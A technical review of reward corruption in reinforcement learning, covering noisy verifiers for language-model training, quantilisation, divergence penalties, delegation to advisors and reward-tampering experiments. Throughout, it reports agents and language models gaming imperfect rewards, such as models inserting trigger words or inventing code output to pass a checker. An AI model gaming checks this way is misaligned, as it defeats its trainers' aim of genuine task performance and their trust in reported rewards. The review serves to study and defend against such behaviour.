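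In practice, the rates must be estimated, so El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, and made half of the correct answers wrong. One real reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. With these estimates, the correction raised Llama's accuracy from 52.52% to 59.21%. For programming, another reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, and the gains were only 1.5 percentage points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

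Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a related correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One version needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck answers the rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that this version scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction, when the researchers made the checker reject certain answer formats. With real checkers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

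It is unclear how much damage random errors do without correction. Rad and colleagues derive an equation for p, the share of wrong answers the model gives to a question:

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here J is 1 − a − b, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, p always falls towards zero. Errors only slow the fall, though the delay can be long. With a perfect checker, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² after t training steps, but with any false negatives it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

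Real training stops long before such limits, and it often penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested Rad and colleagues' prediction by adding errors to the training of two small Qwen models. The gap in accuracy persisted even when the models wrote many more answers per question. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. Gupta and Joshi report in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) that reversing every mark in up to 15% of answer groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7.

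### A budget for corruption

A limit on total corruption can replace an error rate. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu, Tajdini and colleagues study an agent that chooses among the same actions for T rounds. There are no states, so no choice has lasting consequences. Each action is a list of d numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. In every round, an adversary may shift the observed reward of each action.

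The agent's losses depend on how one counts the corruption. Let C be the total error in the actions the agent actually chose, and let C∞ be the total of the largest error in each round, whether or not the agent chose that action. The best achievable regret is then roughly

d√T + dC, or d√T + √d · C∞,

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. For a house with three rooms, d is 3. Over a million rounds, an uncorrupted agent would have a regret of about 3,000, and a total corruption C of 1,000 would add another 3,000. Even then, the average loss is only 0.006 per round.

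To achieve this, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues works in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, it picks at random from the remaining actions, estimates their rewards, and drops any action whose estimate is too far below the best one. The cutoff depends on the corruption budget, which the designers must normally know in advance. The second bound requires random choices because an adversary can predict a deterministic agent's choice and put the whole error there, which raises the corruption term from √d · C∞ to d · C∞.

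A budget helps when corruption is rare or temporary. The shower's reading is too high by 1 in every round, so over a million rounds C∞ is a million even if the robot never goes there. To allow for that much corruption, the algorithm would have to keep every room, including the shower, and the bound would exceed the largest possible loss. Liu and colleagues also show that an agent can learn despite endless errors if each action's error is proportional to how far that action falls short of the best. The best action still looks best when the error is smaller than the shortfall. The shower doesn't meet this condition, because its error is 1 and it falls only 0.8 short of the garden.

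### When the agent chooses where the errors occur

The rate correction fails in the shower for a similar reason. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, it turns the reading of 1 into 1.29, although the true reward is 0. Suppose a house has ten worthless rooms and a broken sensor in one of them reads 1. Someone inspecting these rooms at random would correctly estimate a false-positive rate of 10%. But the robot seeks high rewards, so it settles in the room with the broken sensor and receives a false positive at every step. Re-estimating the rates inside that room would not help, because a is 1 and b is 0 there and the formula divides by zero. A reading that is always 1 carries no information about the true reward.

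The false-positive rate can also change as a language model trains. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, models learned to add and subtract decimals, rewarded by a checker that also accepted near misses. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then received the full reward, and accuracy stopped improving. A correction based on the initial rate would soon have been badly wrong.

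The initial error rate does not predict the outcome either. Accuracy collapsed when the checker accepted any answer containing "python", but levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was "Certainly". Models mostly added "Certainly" to sound reasoning, whereas with "python" they wrote code and invented its output, which ruined the arithmetic. They did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues also found that accuracy could collapse when the checker accepted near misses on one side of the correct answer, but only levelled off when it accepted them on both sides, even though the error rate was strictly higher.

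Even errors that a model cannot exploit may be too uneven to describe with a single rate. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest. They also cite *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which found that Cai and colleagues' correction failed when the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, even with the exact error rates supplied, and that only rechecking the reference answers helped.

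Finding out where a checker errs may be more useful than finding out how often. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a well-known set of programming tasks whose tests accept some faulty programs. Gupta and Joshi report that training on these tests inflated the observed reward by 8.37 points and left accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged, and that the false positives did not multiply over 800 steps. Checking 16 sample programs per task before training showed which tests would reward faulty code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

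Nobody has yet tested either rate correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. When they did this every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the correct checker every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

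## Graded corruption and limits on departing from trusted behaviour

Designers can correct a checker only if they know where or how often it errs, and can avoid corrupt states only if they know which states are corrupt. Without either kind of knowledge, they may still be confident that people who do a task in the ordinary way rarely corrupt the reward signal. Several methods start from that assumption and treat corruption as a matter of degree, or limit how far the agent may depart from behaviour that people already trust.

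### Losses instead of labels

Kosoy's improved formalism for delegative inverse reinforcement learning does not need a sharp line between corrupt and uncorrupt states. The advisor assigns a loss L to every action in every situation. As before, the probability that the advisor takes an action is e^(−βL) times the probability of its most likely action, where β is the advisor's rationality. The advisor therefore never takes an action with infinite loss.

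In the original version, L was the share of value that the action gave up. In the improved version, L can be too low for some actions, as long as it is high enough over a whole history. Whatever policy the agent follows, the discounted sum of L must on average be at least the discounted sum of the value actually given up, apart from a shortfall that vanishes as the horizon grows. The advisor may therefore underrate the harm of some actions if it overrated the harm of the earlier actions that led to them.

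An advisor whose behaviour becomes completely arbitrary once corrupted can still meet this condition, provided that only actions with infinite loss can corrupt it. Milder corruption needs a smaller safeguard. Suppose that, after a certain action, the advisor underrates every loss by up to d. Over 1,000 steps, these errors add up to about 1,000d, so the advisor must have overrated the loss of the corrupting action by at least that much. With β = 200, this gives the following limits.

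| Largest error per step (d) | Extra loss on the corrupting action | Its highest probability, relative to the most likely action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | e^(−200), practically never |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | e^(−20), or 2 in a billion |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | e^(−2), or 0.14 |

At this horizon a wasted step loses 0.001 of the value, so the advisor in the first row no longer minds wasting steps. It could waste the whole horizon, so a healthy advisor must avoid the corrupting action as firmly as a trap. The advisor in the last row may take that action fairly often. Kosoy's earlier proof needs only small changes, and its guarantee still holds. The condition is still demanding in one respect, because a healthy advisor must avoid corruption in proportion to how badly it would judge afterwards.

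### Choosing at random among good states

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor introduced, does not need an advisor. In the version that Everitt and colleagues apply to corrupt rewards, the agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks a random state whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays.

The assumptions are those under which the two agents of Theorem 16 failed: at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, and high rewards are plentiful. At least a share 1 − δ of the states then passes the threshold. In the worst case, all q corrupt states are among them and are truly worth 0. The agent still picks a healthy state with a probability of at least 1 − q/((1−δ)|S|), and earns at least δ per step there. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the average regret to

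1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

The limit is 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. In the house of a hundred rooms with two faulty sensors, it is 0.26, whereas the agents of Theorem 16 could lose 0.99. Choosing at random helps only because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers.

The method can fail in a small house. With a threshold of 0.6, the shower robot chooses at random among the kitchen, the garden and the shower, so it has a one in three chance of staying in the shower for good. It also has to try every room before choosing, which breaks the sensor in the permanent version of the house.

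Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation in the grid of 25 tiles where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. They placed one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and gave the empty tiles a reward of 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
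| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

All three thresholds let the quantiliser choose from the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt tile, because no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing uniformly among them would give average true rewards of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals are close to these averages, but those for one goal are well below, and the paper does not explain why. Results also vary widely between runs, since a quantiliser that settles on one tile gets a true reward of either 0.9 or 0 from then on. With one corrupt tile in 25, the theorem would limit regret to 0.36, but it does not apply here because these grids have too few rewarding tiles.

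Softmax also chooses at random, favouring actions with higher estimated value. The Q-learning agent in the first row used ε-greedy, which usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Both randomise over actions, which fails when many actions lead to the same corrupt state. Suppose one of 100 actions leads to a healthy room worth almost 1, and the other 99 lead to a worthless room whose observed reward is 1. Even a completely random action leads to the worthless room 99% of the time. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two rooms instead, so it has an even chance of choosing the healthy one.

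For environments where the agent can't get much reward by staying in one state, Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantilising agent, which picks at random from a set of policies. It must ensure that these policies collect their rewards in different states, or it may only be choosing between different routes to the same state. The agent must first estimate the value of every policy, which Everitt and colleagues concede is impractical. Its guarantee is also weak wherever the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

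### Limits on a whole course of events

Quantilisation can also start from a trusted policy, and then its safety no longer depends on how many states are corrupt. Suppose that trusted behaviour leads to corruption with probability c, and that the agent makes no course of events more than k times as likely as trusted behaviour would. Then the total probability of all courses that include corruption is at most kc, which is 1% when c = 0.0001 and k = 100. This limit holds whatever the corrupt readings are, and it doesn't require knowing which states are corrupt. Taylor's original quantiliser meets the condition on k by choosing at random from the best 1/k of what the trusted policy might do.

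The factor k must apply to the whole course of events, because an agent that may double the probability of each action can make a course of ten actions 1,024 times as likely. The guarantee also weakens over time. If trusted behaviour corrupts the signal once in a million steps, c is about 0.63 after a million steps, and the bound is useless for any k above 1.6. The factor k also limits success, since a result that trusted behaviour achieves once in a million attempts becomes at most k times as likely.

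Best-of-n selection, a common way of using a language model, satisfies the rule without any special design. The model writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest observed reward, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect reward must lower the true reward, and gives a method, HedgeTune, for finding how hard to select.

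*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the rule more directly. It takes a safe policy and an optimised one, caps the optimised policy's probability for each action at a multiple of the safe policy's, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It uses calibration data to choose a multiple that keeps the estimated risk below a level the designers set. The method assumes that the safe policy itself meets this level.

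### Quantilal control

Kosoy extended quantilisation to Markov decision processes by treating it as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary then assigns hidden penalties to states. The adversary can make them as harmful to the agent as it likes, but their average under the reference policy may not exceed 1. Kosoy proves that the agent's best policy maximises

average observed reward − η × the largest ratio,

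where the ratio compares the share of time that the agent and the reference policy spend in a state, and η sets how seriously to take the penalties. If η is the average amount by which observed reward exceeds true reward under the reference policy, the result is a lower limit on the agent's true reward.

In one example, a reference policy spends 49.5% of its time in the kitchen, 49.5% in the garden and 1% in the shower. Its reward readings are too high by 1 for 1% of the time, so η is 0.01. Under the formula, the robot then spends 98% of its time in the garden and 2% in the shower, which is no more than 1.98 times as long in either room as under the reference policy. Its true reward is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the reference policy. But η has to be roughly right. If the designers set it below 0.002, the extra observed reward outweighs the penalty, and the robot spends all its time in the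 shower.

The robot needs only its present state to follow this policy, as in ordinary planning. Kosoy first showed how to approximate such policies in polynomial time, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of states, and then how to compute them exactly (*Computing an exact quantilal policy*, 2018). These methods make quantilal control far more practical than the general quantiliser of Everitt and colleagues, but the agent must know the rules of its environment beforehand.

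Kosoy planned to combine this with delegation by letting the agent learn the reference policy from its advisor. The advisor would no longer have to avoid every trap, but the agent's regret would include a term for how often the advisor falls into traps. Regret would be measured against the best policy that stays close to the advisor's. Kosoy also expected this approach to cover gradual changes in people's values, which are hard to classify as either corrupt or uncorrupt.

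### When trusted behaviour is itself dangerous

A limit of kc gives no protection if trusted behaviour usually ends in disaster, as it does when the advisor has to find the secret n-bit plan without help. Kosoy designed catastrophe mitigation for such cases, particularly for a hostile AI that people could not stop on their own.

The delegating agent succeeds because it limits single actions rather than whole courses of events. Every digit it writes is one the advisor might have written, but the agent puts them in an order that the advisor would hardly ever find. In dangerous states, the advisor may also make a harmful choice with a small probability ρ at each step, and catastrophes strike at a similar rate. If the best policy needs τ steps on average to reach safety and the planning horizon is h steps, the agent's average regret is at most of the order of

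ρ · τ^(1/4) · h^(3/4),

provided that catastrophes are frequent compared with the horizon and τ is short. A horizon sixteen times as long therefore requires catastrophes to be eight times rarer. In Kosoy's example, ρ is about n^(−5), τ is n and h is about n⁶, so the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4). For a plan of 40 digits, it is about 0.4 if the unspecified constant is 1, and it falls to 0.1 only at 10,000 digits.

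### Divergence penalties

Training for language models usually discourages departures instead of forbidding them. The reference is typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and, according to *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), most implementations measure the distance from it by KL divergence. This is the average, over what the new policy does, of

ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference).

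Training then maximises the observed reward minus w times the divergence, where w is the weight of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(observed reward/w) and rescales the results. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the policy's preference between them depends only on the observed reward. The penalty therefore does not stop the policy from preferring the worse output if its observed reward is higher.

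For the shower robot, suppose each choice of room is a separate output and the reference policy is the one used above.

| Penalty weight w | Share of time in the shower | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The observed reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so it can't be used to tell when the true reward has started to fall. No penalty weight raises the true reward above about 0.72, whereas quantilal control reached 0.78. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off in general terms. A strict penalty keeps the agent's performance near that of its reference policy, and a loose one lets it exploit errors in the reward, so the method needs either a good reference policy or a good reward function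 to come close to the best result.

A limit on KL divergence is also weaker than a cap on the ratio, because the divergence is an average. If no course of events becomes more than 100 times likelier, the divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6, but the reverse does not hold. With c = 0.0001, the cap keeps the probability of corruption at or below 1%, while a policy with a divergence of 4.6 can reach 57%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses language models trained with imperfect checkers, similarly concludes that the probability of a hack is sure to stay small only if it was small under the reference and the divergence is small too, because closeness to the reference limits how much that probability can change.

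Two recent experiments suggest that the penalty only partly determines the outcome. In *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty reduced reward hacking in an image generator, but the paper's own training method, used without the penalty, gave better results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a procedure that repeatedly replaces the reference policy with the current one. In theory, the best policy after k rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty k times weaker. The observed rewards were indeed similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. The outcome therefore also depends on the path training takes, which formulas for the best policy leave out.

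### Comparing where policies lead

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as its reference policy and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its observed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly smaller doses than the reference policy, and the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

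Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They measure the difference by χ² divergence, which averages the ratio of the two frequencies over what the new policy does and subtracts 1. It punishes rare events much more heavily than KL divergence, which uses only the logarithm of the ratio. Let r be the correlation between observed and true reward under the reference policy. They prove that

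gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in observed reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the reference policy, in units of how much the reward varies under it. For the shower robot, r is 0.62. If the robot moves to the garden for good, χ² is about 1, and the theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.72, against 0.69 for the reference policy. (The garden is really worth 0.8.) If it moves to the shower, χ² is 99 and the guarantee disappears. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can provide a guarantee of this kind.

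They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the observed reward was average speed, and a policy without a penalty blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that the cars already on it could go faster. In the tomato garden, every plant looked watered to a robot standing in a sprinkler. The chatbot learned from a small reward model, while a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better.

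| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states to drift into, so for it the last two columns differ only in the type of divergence, and the difference is small. For insulin, comparing visited states produces a large improvement, and there is none without it. These results use the best penalty weight in each case. Designers who can't observe the true reward would have to guess the weight, although the theorem suggests a value if they can estimate r.

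### Extreme rewards and imperfect imitations

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the reference policy produces an output with an observed reward above x with probability 1/x². A new policy does so with probability 10/x and otherwise behaves as before, which raises its average observed reward by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.08 for x = 1,000 and only 0.00015 for x = 1,000,000. A policy can therefore gain any amount of observed reward with almost no divergence, while its true reward stays the same. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward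 without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one set of random inputs gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, despite a divergence of 13.35. The theorem also cannot apply to rewards with an upper limit, such as the robot's readings or a checker's pass and fail. Ordinary reward hacking is still possible with such rewards, as in the shower example. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty cannot be the only reason training on imperfect rewards has worked so far, because real errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

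The reference policy is another source of weakness. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, and that an imitator can't rule out actions those people would never take when it faces an unfamiliar situation. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of 0.5% and the agent assigns the same probability, the agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite. They prove that, after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while keeping its divergence from an ideal imitator within a fixed bound. The bound is small when the event and the goal are simple to describe, and it grows only extremely slowly with more training data.

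In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the language model Mixtral-8x7B played a student, and a trained copy played a teacher whose reward was the positive tone of the student's replies. They capped the teacher's divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 for the whole conversation. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. With a cap of 10, it shifted partly towards silence. A divergence of 10 is enough to make a behaviour certain when the original model shows it in only one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent like this. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the two trained teachers in 85% and 89% of comparisons. Longer conversations under the same cap did not make silence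 rarer, because most of the divergence occurs when the agent starts a behaviour and continuing it adds very little.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it. With high probability, the imitator is therefore never more likely to take an action than those people are, so a policy that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to them. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

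### A separate reward function for every state

Losses, ratios and divergences each reduce a departure to one number. Kosoy's 2019 proposal, which gives every state its own reward function, avoids both this and the division into corrupt and uncorrupt states. For the reversible version of the house, the functions might look like this:

| Judged from | Kitchen | Garden | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen or garden | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
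| Shower | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Kosoy suggests a game with one player for each room. The player in the shower stays there. The player in the garden can foresee this and considers the shower worthless, so that player stays in the garden, and the player in the kitchen moves to the garden. The robot therefore avoids the shower, although nobody has labelled that room corrupt. The same kind of table can describe an owner who comes to care more about the garden and less about the kitchen, which is a change of values with no obvious amount of corruption.

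The robot would have to learn the table from its visits. In one variant, it can ask on each visit what value the current room's reward function assigns to one earlier room. Regret is then the most that any one player could still gain by changing its choices. Kosoy notes that if every room has the same reward function, the players cannot get stuck in an arrangement that is bad for all of them, as they can in many games, because the condition for a solution becomes the standard equation for an optimal policy. When the functions differ, the solution depends on where the robot starts. A robot that starts in the shower stays there, because the shower's reward function determines whether it leaves.

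## What avoidance costs and whether an agent can recover

A robot loses little by looking inside a room if it can always walk out, but it may lose everything if the door locks behind it. The methods described so far make different assumptions about whether the robot can leave, and this accounts for much of the difference in how they treat corrupt states.

Cross-checking and quantilisation, in the form that Everitt and colleagues analyse, require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Both begin with random exploration, which would eventually trap a robot in a house with an inescapable room. The more general quantiliser, which chooses among policies, requires that under any fixed policy, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state does not depend on where it started. An inescapable room breaks this condition too, because a robot that starts there stays there, while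 one that starts in the garden can avoid it. Kosoy's method makes the opposite assumption, since its altered hypotheses contain no way back from any corrupt state, even if the robot could actually leave.

Mancuso and colleagues point out that their detection method does not require an agent that can return from every state. But the algorithm needs a reading from every state, which someone has to collect. In their grids, the agent collected them by walking into the corrupt cells, and it began the next episode back at the start.

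Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that mistakes are recoverable. According to Kosoy, proofs that an agent's regret stays low usually either assume an environment without traps or divide time into episodes. Episodic proofs either return the agent to its starting state after each episode or evaluate each episode taking the damage from earlier ones as given. In the second case, an agent that falls into a trap in its third episode can still have low regret, because from the fourth episode on even the best policy could achieve nothing. Algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a video game, but not in Kosoy's examples of spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, if no simulation captures all the details that matter.

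### When one look is worth the risk

Suppose the house gains a new room where the sensor reads 1. With probability p, the room is corrupt and its true reward is 0; otherwise the reading is correct. The robot can stay in the garden and receive a reward of 0.8 per step, or it can enter the room for one step, after which an independent check shows whether the reading is correct. The discount factor is 0.99.

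Staying in the garden is worth 80, and a healthy new room is worth 100. If the room turns out to be corrupt and the robot can leave, it receives 0 for one step and then returns to the garden, for a total of 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. Entering is therefore worth

(1 − p) × 100 + p × 79.2 = 100 − 20.8p,

which is more than 80 whenever p is below about 0.96. The robot should look even if the room is very probably corrupt. If it cannot leave, a corrupt room is worth 0 in total, so entering is worth 100(1 − p). That is more than 80 only when p is below 0.2.

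The robot may not know whether it could leave. If z is the probability that a corrupt room is inescapable, entering is worth 100(1 − p) + 79.2p(1 − z). At p = 0.5, this exceeds 80 only if z is below about 24%.

| Probability that the room is corrupt | Entering pays if the chance that corruption is permanent is below |
|---|---|
| Under 0.2 | any value |
| 0.3 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 2% |
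| Above 0.96 | never pays |

A longer horizon makes exploration more attractive only if the robot can leave the room. Extending the horizon from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the limit from 0.96 to 0.996, because one wasted step matters less. The limit for an inescapable room stays at 0.2 for every horizon, because the robot risks losing the same share of a larger total.

The independent check matters as much as the exit. Without it, the robot reads 1 inside the room whether or not the room is corrupt, so it never learns that it should leave. Entering is then worthwhile only when p is below 0.2, even if the door stays open. The check also matters in the permanent version of the shower, where the first shower breaks the sensor. A robot that has an independent check and remembers what the garden is worth can walk back and lose only one step, but a robot that relies on its sensor can't recover this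 way.

If somebody can check the room while the robot waits in the garden, most of the dilemma disappears. Waiting one step for the answer is worth 99.8 − 19.8p, which is never less than the 80 from ignoring the room. If the room is inescapable, waiting is also better than entering at once unless p is below 0.0025. Delegating to an advisor can provide this check if the advisor knows whether the room is corrupt.

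Kosoy's agent is eventually more cautious than these figures require. If p is 0.15 and the room is inescapable, an agent that maximises its expected reward goes in, and 15% of the time it loses everything. Kosoy wants average regret to approach zero in every environment the agent considers possible, but if the room is corrupt, an agent that enters loses 0.8 per step, however long the horizon. Under Kosoy's threshold for a horizon of 160,000 steps, the agent would not enter on its own until p fell below 0.05.

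### What staying out gives up

An agent loses nothing by avoiding corrupt states if some optimal policy never enters one, and the main guarantees for both avoidance and estimation assume something close to this. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires that every uncorrupt state offer a nearly optimal action that is certain to lead to another uncorrupt state. Mancuso and colleagues' optimality theorem requires an optimal policy that meets no corrupt states, an assumption they call "very strong", especially where chance affects what happens next.

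But suppose the only way from the kitchen to the garden is a corridor with a faulty sensor. Crossing takes one step and has a true reward of 0. The robot can cross and earn 79.2, or stay in the kitchen and earn 60. In Kosoy's altered hypotheses, the corridor becomes the absorbing state, so the robot can no longer reach the garden, although the garden's sensor works perfectly. The robot therefore stays in the kitchen and gives up 19.2, about a quarter of the attainable value, to avoid one misleading reading. As the horizon grows, the loss approaches 0.2 per step.

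No advisor can meet Kosoy's conditions in this house. The advisor must never enter the corridor, but it must sometimes take an action that wastes no reward, and entering the corridor is the only such action available in the kitchen. The designers could judge the advisor by the altered house, where staying in the kitchen is the best choice. The proof would work, but it would compare the robot only with policies that stay out of the corridor, so the regret bound would approach zero even as the robot kept losing the value of the garden.

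Accidents cause a similar problem. Suppose the garden has a wet path, and at each step the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sliding into the shower whatever it does. In the reversible version of the house, the robot walks out and still averages almost 0.8 per step. In the altered hypotheses, the first slip ends all reward. The best achievable average there is 0.73 for a horizon of 100 steps, 0.40 for 1,000 and 0.008 for 100,000. Over a long horizon, a guarantee of nearly optimal performance in the altered house therefore ensures almost no reward, even though the robot may do well in the real one.

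Mancuso and colleagues' learner changes the reward of a corrupt state but can still pass through it. It would cross the corridor as long as its lower limit for the corridor's true reward was above −19.2. It could therefore still find the best route in the grid where that route led through corrupt cells, although the theorem did not cover that case.

Their inequalities also limit how much such a learner can lose. Its policy earns at least as much true reward as the sum of the lower limits along its path, and that sum is at least as high as the one for the truly best policy. The learner therefore loses at most the total by which the limits undervalue the corrupt states on the best policy's path. Suppose the shower's sensor is faulty but showering is truly worth 1. With a lower limit of 0.7, the robot stays in the garden and loses 0.2 per step, within the guaranteed maximum of 0.3. With a lower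 limit of 0.9, which is still too low, it showers and loses nothing, because the error doesn't change its choice. But if the designers choose the distances between states badly, the supposed lower limit may be higher than the true reward, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Tampering that leaves no lasting damage

The option to recover also does not help an agent that fails to learn to use it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied agents that could tamper with their reward without changing anything permanently. The agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The reward for success is at most 1 and is higher for faster solutions.

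The agents also received a satisfaction reward loosely modelled on hunger. They had three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started every episode at 0.5, grew slowly, and fell when the agent satisfied it. The reward at each step was the decrease in the sum of the squared needs, so growing needs gave a negative reward. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting sum minus the final one, which can be at most 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. An agent cannot exceed this limit by satisfying the same need again and again, because it loses reward each time the need regrows.

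Metoyer gave some agents a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it tampered with the reward function's input, as the false GPS position did for the self-driving car. For the control agents, the same action did nothing. Metoyer trained 20 agents per setting, with the same random seeds in both conditions, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training.

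| Task | Growth of needs per step | Learning signal rescaled within each batch | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents thus solved 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it.

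The tampering was fully reversible. After the agent presses the button, its needs grow back to 0.5 within 80 steps at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one, unless it satisfies them in the meantime. Every new episode resets the needs, and the button does not affect the key or the door. The environment therefore contains no trap, yet nearly all the agents with the button failed throughout their two million training steps.

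Failing the task did not earn more observed reward either. An agent that fails can collect at most 0.75 in an episode. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that every layout had a route that solved the task with one or two presses and earned at least 1.46. The best policy here tampers briefly and then solves the task, whereas in Africa and Ting's theorem manipulation is the best way to maximise observed reward. The failure therefore comes from the learning process.

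### How the policies became stuck

Overall, the agents chose their actions almost at random instead of mostly pressing the button. Depending on the setting, they pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, while an agent acting at random would press it on 14%. In DoorKey, they usually found the key (in 73–92% of episodes) but seldom opened the door (in 14–17%).

All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button reached the goal at least once, and half had done so within about 27,000 steps. Metoyer expected that at least a fifth of those that later failed would have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of the 77 had, so most of the failed agents had not learned a skill that tampering could make them lose.

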